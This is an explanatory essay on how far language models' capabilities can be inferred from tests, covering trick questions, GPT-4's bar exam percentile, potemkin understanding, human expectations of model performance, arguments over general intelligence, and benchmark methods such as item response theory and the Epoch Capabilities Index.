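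He had better evidence than analogies. OpenAI's paper had reported a below-chance score for GPT-3 on the Word in Context benchmark, and better prompting raised it to over 70 percent. GPT-3 also did much better at arithmetic when users put commas in long numbers. Anyone who had taken the first results as the limit of GPT-3's ability would have badly underestimated it.

The rule is a sound warning to hasty critics, but a success doesn't always prove knowledge. GPT-3 chose its words partly at random, and users could ask again until they liked the answer. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a LessWrong discussion from the same period, pointed out that users then shared the interesting transcripts and not the dull failures. If a model has a one in ten chance of guessing an answer, 20 attempts will produce at least one correct answer 88 percent of the time. Gwern replied that bad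 prompting distorts results more. He argued that picking the best samples might make a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts look perfect, whereas a bad prompt can reduce a model's success rate from 100 percent to one in billions.

Luck matters more on some tasks than on others. No system writes a good parody of Hemingway by chance, but many could get a yes-or-no question right that way. A model may also have memorized the answer, and repeating the question won't reveal this, because the model will get it right every time.

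Part of the disagreement came from the word "can". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of success on each. Below a tiny bound, success is effectively impossible. Above a much higher threshold, set to exclude lucky guesses, the model has the capability. A task that GPT-3 got right one time in five would lie in between. Gwern would see that result as a sign of knowledge that a better prompt might bring out, Marcus and Davis would see it as proof that the model is unreliable, and both views could be right.

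Failure can still be evidence that a model lacks an ability, and it is stronger evidence when the evaluator has searched more thoroughly. In an invented example, an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability. If a quick attempt would bring out the ability 40 percent of the time when it is there, a failure raises the chance that the model lacks it to only about 63 percent. If a thorough search over prompts, examples and settings would succeed 95 percent of the time, a failure raises that chance to about 95 percent. Trying one bad prompt a hundred times is not a thorough search. With the randomness switched off, GPT-3 would give the same wrong answer every time, even if another setting would nearly always produce the right one.

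Gwern himself found a persistent failure when he tested GPT-3 on parity, which means deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two possible answers stayed almost exactly equal however many worked examples he added. That is much stronger evidence than a list of wrong answers, because a model close to learning parity would have given the right answer a slightly higher probability. Even so, it only shows that GPT-3 couldn't learn parity from examples in the prompt while answering in one step. A model that writes out its working might be able to do it.

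### Knowing, doing and trying

Psychologists had long faced this problem with subjects who couldn't explain themselves. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied their distinction between competence and performance to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language. For example, a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

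When psychologists show babies puppet shows in which an object floats in mid-air, the babies stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. They apparently know that unsupported things fall, even though they drop their favourite toys as if they didn't. Poor control of their hands may hide what they know. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to talk, but that might only be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His teachers had removed the obvious obstacle, so in his case it was reasonable to conclude from the failure that he lacked the ability.

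When a machine fails a test, the evaluator can list what might have got in the way, such as a confusing format, an unlucky sample or a developer's filter, then remove it and test again. Davis (2022) did something close to this in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, though he warned that his selection of examples somewhat favoured failures. He wrote that Sally's cow died yesterday, asked when it would be alive again, and added "Let's think step by step", a phrase known to improve answers. GPT-3's answer was an estimated nine months. Davis tried six wordings of this question, including one that specified "the literal sense of eating grass and giving milk", and none of the answers was a plain "never". Then he asked whether the cow would *ever* be alive again, and GPT-3 answered that it would not.

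So GPT-3 had the relevant fact about death but failed to use it when the question was worded as if the cow would come back. It had similarly answered Lacker's question about the eyes on his foot without correcting the premise. This is a real weakness, but a more specific one than having no idea what a cow is.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin use this distinction to define capability. They propose that having a capability means a model would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, and their account doesn't require a model to want anything. A failure counts against the capability only if the model was trying to do the task. Lacker's prompt set up a quiz in which every question had a confident answer, so GPT-3 may have been continuing the quiz rather than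 judging whether the questions made sense.

Harding and Sharadin also reject a definition close to Gwern's, on which a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some conditions. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gets the right answer without adding anything. If any prompt is allowed, the prompt can supply the answer. Harding and Sharadin therefore require that success not be a coincidence, which also excludes memorised answers. They let the standard of reliability vary with the ability, since a single success at something like producing hate speech may be cause for concern.

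It is hard to tell whether a model tried to do a task. If success were the only evidence of trying, nobody could show that a model lacks an ability, because its defenders could blame every failure on not trying. An evaluator needs some other evidence that it tried. A wrong number in reply to a sum suggests that the model was at least doing arithmetic, while a knock-knock joke suggests that it was responding to the prompt as something other than a sum.

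### Strawberries and the car wash

Single trick questions have stayed popular. In 2024 people shared screenshots of chatbots saying there are two r's in "strawberry", when there are three. The usual explanation is that language models receive text in chunks of several characters rather than letter by letter. Gwern had already listed this encoding in 2020 as one of four common causes of GPT-3's mistakes. It is a constraint on performance in Firestone's sense, and it puts the model in a position a bit like that of someone asked to spell a word they have only heard. The remedy is to have the model spell out the word before counting.

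In 2026 the favourite trick question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash fifty metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Jagged Intelligence*, a page of notes on uneven ability, repeats the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's point that the same model can reorganise a program of 100,000 lines or find an unknown security hole, but still answer that you should walk to the car wash.

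Such an answer more plausibly comes from failing to use the fact that washing a car requires the car, as with Sally's cow, than from not knowing it. It is hard to believe that a model that can find security holes doesn't know this. The wording may also mislead the model, because people don't normally mention a distance unless it matters, and most advice about fifty-metre trips is to walk. An evaluator could separate these explanations by asking the model what has to be at the car wash before the staff can start. The explanation makes no difference to a user who asked the question in the ordinary way and got bad advice.

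One screenshot can't show whether a current model passes a trick question, because the model's answers vary, so a tester has to ask many times. Once a question has gone viral, its answer is also widely available online, where the next model can learn it. Counting the r's in "strawberry" is now a poor test of whether a model can count letters, and a less famous word would be better.

Such a failure by a person would imply a lot about their other abilities, because people learn easy things before hard ones. Critics of GPT-3 relied on this order when they inferred a general lack of understanding from a silly mistake. Karpathy's comparison shows that the order doesn't hold for language models, so a model's wrong answer about a car wash is hardly any evidence about its ability to program. It is better evidence about other tasks in which the right answer depends on an unstated requirement.

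To find out, an evaluator needs more than one question. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because the failure might come from an unstable output, ambiguous wording or a mistake by the software that reads the answers. It proposes grouping test items with the same structure and looking for a consistent pattern across the group. For the car wash, the group might include a dog that needs an injection at the vet's next door, or a bicycle with a flat tyre and a repair shop across the road. If the model also leaves the dog and the bicycle at home, it has a general problem with unstated requirements. If it forgets only the car, the problem is probably specific to that question.

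## Human exams for language models and the inference from success

People tend to underestimate a model when they interpret its mistakes as they would a person's, but they can overestimate it when they interpret its successes that way, especially success in exams. Employers trust someone who has passed a legal or medical exam to do many things the exam didn't test, and it is natural to extend that trust to a model with the same score.

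### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI launched GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Its score was supposedly in the top 10 percent of test-takers, and the figure soon appeared in newspapers and law journals.

OpenAI didn't explain how it calculated GPT-4's percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that it roughly fits a chart of scores from a February sitting of the Illinois exam. Most February candidates have already failed the exam in July, and they score much lower than July candidates. The median was about 264 out of 400 at one February sitting, compared with about 282 in July. GPT-4 scored 298, which is close to the 90th percentile in February but only about the 68th in July.

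Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time test-takers and with the first-timers who passed. These estimates use official averages and assume that scores follow a bell curve.

| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

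His abstract gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th for the whole exam among those who passed. The researchers who first analysed GPT-4's exam performance rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Even by his figures, GPT-4 did far better than its predecessor, which would have been in the bottom tenth.

The difference between the two halves of the exam matters more than the dispute over the total. Among people who passed, GPT-4 beat about two-thirds on the multiple-choice questions but only 15 percent on the essays, which are closer to lawyers' daily work. Martínez also found problems with how the original researchers had graded the essays, so the essay result is uncertain. But a weak essay score would be consistent with OpenAI's own results, which put GPT-4 between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a high-school exam in English literature.

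### What the exam doesn't need to ask

A law graduate who passes the bar exam can also phone a client, notice that the client is leaving something out, and remember the next week what they agreed. The exam doesn't test these skills because nearly everyone who takes it learned them long before law school. A model that gives the same answers may lack some of the skills the examiners took for granted, and its score doesn't show which ones.

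Martínez doubts that the exam measures lawyers well, since it covers general principles instead of the law of any particular state, and practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. He adds that although the exam is closed-book, GPT-4 effectively had the book open because it had absorbed so much text in training. In a 2026 essay for *The Yale Review*, also called *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly argues that human exams rest on the assumption that the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. She cites a programming benchmark where GPT-4 did extremely well on problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

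A huge memory is an advantage, as it would be for a lawyer who could recall every textbook, but it changes what a correct answer implies. A person who knows an obscure rule of evidence has probably spent years studying law and learned a good deal else along the way, whereas a model that knows it was probably trained on text containing the rule.

### Keystone questions

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn this intuition into a formal account of when a human exam is a valid test of a model. They start by observing that people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will write haiku that are all wrong in the same way.

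Suppose people only ever have one of three ideas of what a haiku is: the correct one, the 5-8-5 one, or "any poem with three lines". An examiner could then find out who understands haiku by showing each candidate just one 5-8-5 poem and asking whether it is a haiku. Only people with the correct idea would say no.

Mancoridis and colleagues call such a question, or the smallest set of questions that does the same job, a keystone. In their notation, *X* is the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, and an interpretation *f* labels each of them as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of examples such that

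if *f* is in *F*<sub>h</sub> and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

The important condition is that *f* belongs to *F*<sub>h</sub>. A model might count syllables correctly except in poems about snow, a mistake no person would make. It could reject the 5-8-5 poem and still be wrong about thousands of others. Mancoridis and colleagues call success like this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They prove that keystones are valid tests of models if models can have exactly the same interpretations as people. Keystones would also be valid if every misunderstanding a model could have were one that a person could have.

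An exam can still predict results on more questions of the same kind. Keystones are supposed to support a broader inference, from success on the exam to the ability to do everything else that a person who understands the concept can do.

The definition is very strict because *f* has to match *f*\* on every piece of text, so one misjudged poem is enough to fail. Finding some potemkin understanding in a model is therefore not very surprising, and the practical question is how often it causes problems.

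### Defining a concept and using it

To measure this, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. Of the 224 definitions, 94.2 percent were correct.

The models then had to use the concepts by judging whether examples fit them, writing examples on request, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed at 40 percent of the writing tasks and 40 percent of the editing tasks. It also misclassified about 28 percent of examples, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Failure rates for writing ranged from 23 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62 percent for Qwen2-VL. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme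 but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it acknowledged that the word didn't rhyme.

Such cases suggest that a model's answers about a concept may not all come from one consistent idea of it. Mancoridis and colleagues tested this by asking models to write examples or non-examples of a concept and then, in a separate query, to classify what they had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time, but o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2 percent of the time. Even then, not all models were this inconsistent.

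A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, makes some fair criticisms of the experiment. It points out that students also memorise definitions without being able to apply them, and that the study had no human participants to show how often this happens. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but these don't measure how often students fail in this way. The post also complains that the researchers doubled the classification figure, to 55 percent, so that random guessing would equal 100 percent. It then halves the figures for writing and editing as well, although the paper does not describe those as doubled.

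A harder problem is that only about 13 of the models' 224 definitions were wrong. To learn whether a correct definition predicts correct use, one would compare concepts that a model defined correctly with concepts it defined wrongly, and 13 is too few for a useful comparison. The experiment shows that models often failed to use concepts they had defined correctly, but it can't show how much more often they failed with concepts they had defined wrongly.

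Mancoridis and colleagues also considered whether one definition is too easy a keystone. They simulated adding correctly classified examples to it, and counted a concept as understood if the model then correctly answered ten more questions about its use. The longer keystones helped only modestly. But if the model had to get all ten questions right, the standard was demanding, since a model that gets each question right 90 percent of the time would get all ten right only 35 percent of the time.

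In a second, automated procedure, a model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded its own answers. It also graded answers that it had deliberately made slightly wrong. The grades were wrong about 31 percent of the time, and Mancoridis and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on potemkin understanding. Calling it a lower bound seems too strong. In their example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked the answer wrong. That mistake could be a slip in counting generations, which people who understand cousins often make.

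### The same gap in newer models

The seven models are now old. Later experiments suggest that the gap has narrowed but not disappeared, though none repeats the original experiment exactly. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable answers. On one group of problems, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.93 to 0.96 at judging. At listing, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and Claude scored 0.08 lower. Both had a large gap on code. However, the models were tested with extended reasoning switched off, and reasoning closed the gap wherever a model could work through an explicit rule.

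*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models that can state what a character in a story knows also use that knowledge when answering further, "applied" questions. On one benchmark, models did markedly worse on the applied questions. On another, the gap ranged from 8.5 percentage points to slightly below zero, and on a third, a Qwen model did 7.3 points better on the applied questions. Better prompts and further training both recovered some of the lost performance, so at least part of the gap came from models not using knowledge they already had.

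In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Eshuijs and colleagues (2026) think that "illusion" is the wrong word for such cases. In people, the abilities to do a task, explain it and spot mistakes in it are correlated, though imperfectly, because the principles someone cites usually guide what they do. In a language model, these abilities may come from separate mechanisms. When Claude explained how it had done a calculation, it described a sound method, but researchers who examined its internal workings found that it had used a different one. A model that defines a rhyme scheme and then breaks it might lack a mechanism for rhyming, have one but not use it, use it badly, or override its correct result. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that the model's answers alone can't show which of these explanations is right.

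One remedy would be to write new keystones based on the mistakes that models make. This would work only if models shared a limited set of mistakes, as people do, and one small experiment suggests that they may not. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave three leading models a physics test with several stages, five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three times, GPT-5.5 twice and Gemini 3.1 Pro once. Five trials each are too few to rank the models, but they failed in different places. Gemini failed the first stage in four of its five trials, while Claude never did, and GPT-5.5 repeatedly failed at a later point that Claude always passed. A keystone written for one of these models could therefore miss the weaknesses of the others.

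### How people generalise from the answers they see

Most people who decide what to use a chatbot for have never read a benchmark result. They try a few questions and guess how well it will answer others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people make these guesses.

The researchers recruited people online, showed them a question, and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The participants then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey didn't name the model. They collected 18,972 of these examples, using 16,347 questions from 79 benchmark tasks that ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles.

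For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model answer one didn't change people's opinion of how it would do on the other. For example, an answer about a television sitcom gave them no reason to revise their opinion of the model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore used early responses to find pairs more likely to change people's minds, such as one question about chemistry and another about metabolism.

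People's revisions were fairly predictable. BERT, a small language model trained on the survey responses, could tell a pair that changed people's minds from one that didn't 81 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when using only whether the first answer was correct. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46 percent of the time) than after a right one (32 percent). If a model knows something basic about colours, people conclude little about its knowledge of chemistry, but if it gets the colours wrong, they expect it to fail at chemistry too, because they assume that models learn easy things first, as people do.

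Vafa and colleagues then tested how well these expectations matched the answers of eight models, from small open ones to GPT-4. They gave each model 500 random pairs of questions and used BERT to estimate how confident people would be in the second answer after seeing the first. A model scored well if people would be confident in its right answers and doubtful of its wrong ones. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 did best, with 0.569, and a small model called Alpaca did worst, with 0.466. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, to represent uses such as medical advice, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and Alpaca the highest, 0.392.

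Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people trust them too widely. A stronger model answers more of people's first questions correctly, which probably makes them more confident in its later answers, including the wrong ones.

Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, the score almost entirely measures doubt about wrong answers. GPT-4's score implies that people would have had about 62 percent confidence in its mistakes, compared with 61 percent for Alpaca's. This one-point difference is weak evidence of a reversal, since it comes from only 500 pairs, with BERT used in place of people. The scores are better evidence that people would have been overconfident in every model's mistakes.

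The reasoning behind the conclusion is sound, though, and Vafa and colleagues illustrate it with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable. Suppose a user has 100 questions in each of these three subjects. The user soon finds the first model's limits, gives it only the arithmetic questions, and gets 100 right answers. After watching the second model solve a multivariable problem, the user gives it all 300 questions and gets 100 wrong answers, even though this model can do everything the first can.

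### The case for general intelligence from breadth

Even if one exam is weak evidence of a model's other abilities, success on many different tests may be strong evidence. Four academics at the University of California San Diego argued this in *Nature* in February 2026. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks work in philosophy, Mikhail Belkin in machine learning and Leon Bergen in linguistics. They concluded that current language models already have human-level general intelligence.

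As Johnson described the argument for the university, general intelligence is defined by its breadth and depth, meaning strong performance in many domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. The standard is an individual person. No person is perfect or a master of every subject, so a model doesn't have to be either. It also doesn't have to work as a brain does or have a body. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

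Chen and his colleagues want to judge machines' intelligence as people judge each other's, from behaviour. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." They sort the evidence into tiers. The lowest covers ordinary conversation, and the next covers expert work such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. They argue that models have passed both. The highest tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which they don't demand of people.

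This argument relies on much less extrapolation than the bar exam argument did. Nobody needs to infer from a model's law exam that it can program, because people have watched it program. The argument still relies on extrapolating from the tasks tested in each domain to the rest of that domain, and from the tested domains to untested ones.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputed the premise about evidence in the Daily Nous discussion. When people infer intelligence from someone's behaviour, he argues, they also know that a human brain produced it and that the person wasn't reading the answers off a phone. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but would have to look harder in a town where many people make convincing fake fruit. On this view, demanding more evidence from a machine isn't prejudice, because engineers built it to produce this sort of output. Maudlin would accept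 the inference more readily for a silicon-based alien, which would presumably have evolved somewhat as people did.

Maudlin also holds that behaviour alone could never show that a system is intelligent, since a machine like Ned Block's, which only looks up stored replies, would behave intelligently without being intelligent. This objection matters more for whether to call a system intelligent than for what it is capable of. His point about background knowledge applies to both, because what evaluators know about a system's origins affects how far they can trust a correct answer to generalise.

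Vannacci (2026) went further in a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, arguing that people and models aren't comparable black boxes because engineers know that a language model works by predicting the next piece of text through statistical optimisation. In his view, that mechanism explains the model's behaviour without any need to invoke intelligence. But knowing that GPT-4 predicts text would not have told anyone whether it could pass the bar exam. Bergen says, in Johnson's account, that researchers don't understand why they succeeded in building such capable systems. And a complete explanation of someone's brain in terms of neurons wouldn't show that they lacked intelligence.

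Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that artificial general intelligence originally meant flexible and reliable performance in new situations. They say that success on benchmarks, even many of them, doesn't establish this, because companies train models on similar material. They cite a comparison in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people withheld judgment and the models gave confident verdicts. They also play down models' solutions to open mathematical problems as recombinations of known techniques, sometimes on obscure questions. This objection has become much weaker as models have solved harder and more famous problems.

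*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises an older version of this objection, from the AI researcher François Chollet, who holds that benchmarks measure skill and that a developer can produce skill with enough training data. Great Falls would have passed Dennett's test for great cities in a similar way, by hiring a few musicians and a cook. But a town that kept hiring until it had everything people want from a great city would have become one. The objection is therefore strong for tasks unlike anything the developer trained the model on, and weak for other tasks.

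The claim Chen and his colleagues were making also caused some confusion. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. In the Daily Nous discussion, Daniel Story pointed out that some of those tasks involve controlling a body, which Chen and his colleagues later say general intelligence doesn't require. A narrower definition makes their conclusion easier to defend, but we can then infer less from it about what a model can do.

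### Mitchell's argument from jaggedness

Mitchell's essay, published four months after the *Nature* comment, takes a very different view of the same kind of system. She writes that for people, "one kind of skill can often predict abilities at similar skills", but that this isn't true of AI. Her evidence is that models fail unexpectedly on problems that closely resemble ones they can solve. She also warns that a model can be right for the wrong reasons. A neural network that classified skin lesions very accurately relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors often included one when photographing malignant lesions. She concludes that benchmark scores rarely predict what a system can do in the real world, where a job is more than a collection of separate tasks.

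Her main example is a word problem from a study by researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, because the small kiwis still count. All the models in the study did substantially worse when the researchers added irrelevant details like this to simple word problems.

Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion of the *Nature* comment, contains another example. The statistician Gary Smith had asked chatbots to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew it well but placed the labels almost at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot. Another commenter replied that developers had probably trained the image and language components separately and joined them later, and that better engineering would fix the problem. If so, the gap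 may be temporary, but it supports Mitchell's point while it lasts, since drawing an ear and pointing to one are closely related skills in a child but may depend on different components in a chatbot.

Still, "does not predict" is a strong claim to base on examples of failure. The examples prove that a success sometimes misleads, but not that it is uninformative. Scores on different benchmarks are correlated across models, so a model that beats its rivals at one thing will often beat them at others. This correlation is compatible with Mitchell's examples, since even the best model available could fail unpredictably on particular problems.

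### An experiment that could separate the two views

Chen and his colleagues are discussing how much a model can do, while Mitchell is discussing whether one success predicts the next, so both could be right. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 varied tasks and writes a new version of each that people would consider equivalent. A model passes 900 of the originals.

Suppose the model then passes 98 percent of the new versions of tasks it had passed, and 20 percent of the new versions of tasks it had failed. Its success on a task would be an excellent guide to its success on the new version, and Mitchell would be wrong about this model. Now suppose that it passes 90 percent of the new versions in both groups. Its success on a task would not help predict whether it passes the new version, as Mitchell claims, but the model would still have passed nine-tenths of a very wide range of tasks, as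 Chen and his colleagues claim. Their argument would be much weaker if the model passed, for example, only 60 percent of the new versions overall, because its results on the originals would then have overstated its breadth. People would also have to take both versions to confirm that the new ones were no harder.

The Apple researchers had run a similar test in the main part of their study, without the irrelevant details. They took 100 questions from a school mathematics benchmark and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. They reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the variants, and suggested that the models weren't really reasoning.

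Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of those models. Using a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty, they found a significant change in only 8 of the 20. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although the Apple researchers had said otherwise. Accounting for the larger numbers removed the effect in half of the eight models. In five of the eight, the effect also disappeared under each of four other prompt wordings.

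Długosz and colleagues left questions with irrelevant details out of their study, so it doesn't refute the kiwi result. The 20 models are also small and outdated, so the experiment can't show what current ones can do. But it does show that a model can easily appear to fail to generalise because the variant is slightly harder than the original. A model that can add 12 and 15 but not 1,247 and 3,865 has trouble with arithmetic, though it may still have understood the question.

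## Benchmark scores and the case for one general factor

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, ranked models on about 15 benchmarks and correlated the rankings to measure how similar they were. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same subject, such as two on coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different subjects.

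Someone who knows only how a model ranks in mathematics can therefore make a decent guess at how it ranks in coding. This is the strongest evidence for inferring an AI model's general capability from a few quick tests, and it is hard to reconcile with Mitchell's claim that one skill doesn't predict another. How well it supports such inferences depends on why the scores correlate and which models the evaluator is comparing.

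### How factor analysis works

To look for a general factor among AI models, researchers use a method that grew out of the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 work on mental tests. They start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and then:

1. Rescale each column so that the average model scores 0 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.
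3. Suppose that each score has two parts, *x* = *λf* + *e*. Here *f* is the model's level on the common factor, and the loading *λ* is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor. The remainder *e* covers luck and any skill that only this benchmark needs.
4. Find the loadings that best reproduce the correlations.

If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. Suppose law and coding correlate at 0.72, law and mathematics at 0.63, and coding and mathematics at 0.56. Loadings of 0.9 for law, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for mathematics reproduce all three correlations, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Squaring a benchmark's loading gives the share of its variance (the square of its standard deviation) that the factor accounts for, which is 81 percent for law and 49 percent for mathematics.

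Fitting three correlations with three loadings is too easy to prove much. Twelve benchmarks have 66 correlations, so it would be a real finding if 12 loadings nearly reproduced them all. If they don't, the researcher adds another factor, and usually keeps it only if it is larger than the factors found in tables of random numbers.

The result summarises the correlations but doesn't show what causes them. Models could differ in some general ability, or some companies could spend more than others on everything.

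### A hundred questions in place of 14,000

Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, works with single questions and puts questions and test-takers on one scale. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model with ability *θ* answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance. For a model one unit more able, the chance is 88 percent on a question with a slope of 2 but only 62 percent on one with a slope of 0.5, so the steeper question is better at telling apart models near that level.

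Researchers collect many models' answers to many questions and use a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. A new model then only has to answer a few of the questions. Its answers give an estimate of its ability, and the formula turns that estimate into a probability of success on each remaining question.

Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used this approach to shorten MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They used results from three-quarters of the 395 models in their data to learn what each question demands. They sorted the questions into 100 groups with similar demands, chose one question from each, and weighted it by the size of its group. From those 100 answers they estimated the other models' full scores with an average error of about 2 percentage points.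 Among 99 models they examined more closely, only one, a very weak model, had an error above 4 points.

Random sampling alone achieves much of this reduction. For a model that gets 70 percent right, 100 questions drawn at random would give an average error of about 3.7 points, and about 330 would bring it down to 2. Going from 14,000 questions to 330 therefore needs no theory of ability, and careful selection accounts for the remaining reduction. The result also isn't evidence for a single factor, because Polo and colleagues described each model using several abilities.

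The method is least reliable for models with unusual strengths. Polo and colleagues warn of larger errors for a model with a jagged profile within one benchmark, failing simple questions but answering complicated ones. They tested the method on 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance. Errors grew noticeably when they chose the questions just by matching earlier models' right and wrong answers, but only slightly when they used item response theory.

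The formula also assumes that a more able model has a better chance on every question. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked this with three series of six models, ordering each series by overall performance and collecting 20 answers per model to each question. They flagged questions on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would easily explain. These made up 4 to 8 percent of the questions on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 48 to 58 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some flagged questions had faulty answers or scoring. The figures also may not hold for the best models, because two of the series contained no model above 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Still, a handful of GPQA questions is a riskier sample than a handful from MATH.

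### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Scores on a shortened MMLU only predict scores on the rest of MMLU. The Epoch Capabilities Index is more ambitious and treats whole benchmarks as if they were exam questions. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes how the index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale using models tested on more than one of them. If one model was tested on benchmarks A and B, and another on B and C, their results on B help place A and C on the same scale. The index can therefore compare models released years apart that were never tested on the same benchmark.

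Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the formula above, with the model's capability in place of *θ* and the benchmark's difficulty in place of *b*. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. Epoch also gives each model a range of plausible values. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent after adjustment, since scores near the ends of a benchmark are weak evidence of how capable the model is.

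The scores used in the index vary in reliability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, explains that results from outside sources generally come from tests that didn't run every model with the same supporting software. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that developers may report only their best scores, which Epoch tries to offset with its own tests and independent leaderboards. The *FAQ* also says that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its field.

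According to the FAQ, a rise of ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, raises the possibility that benchmark data can only show which model is better, not by how much. The index calculates the distances between models by assuming that scores follow an S-shaped curve, so a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others. It would change the order of the models much less.

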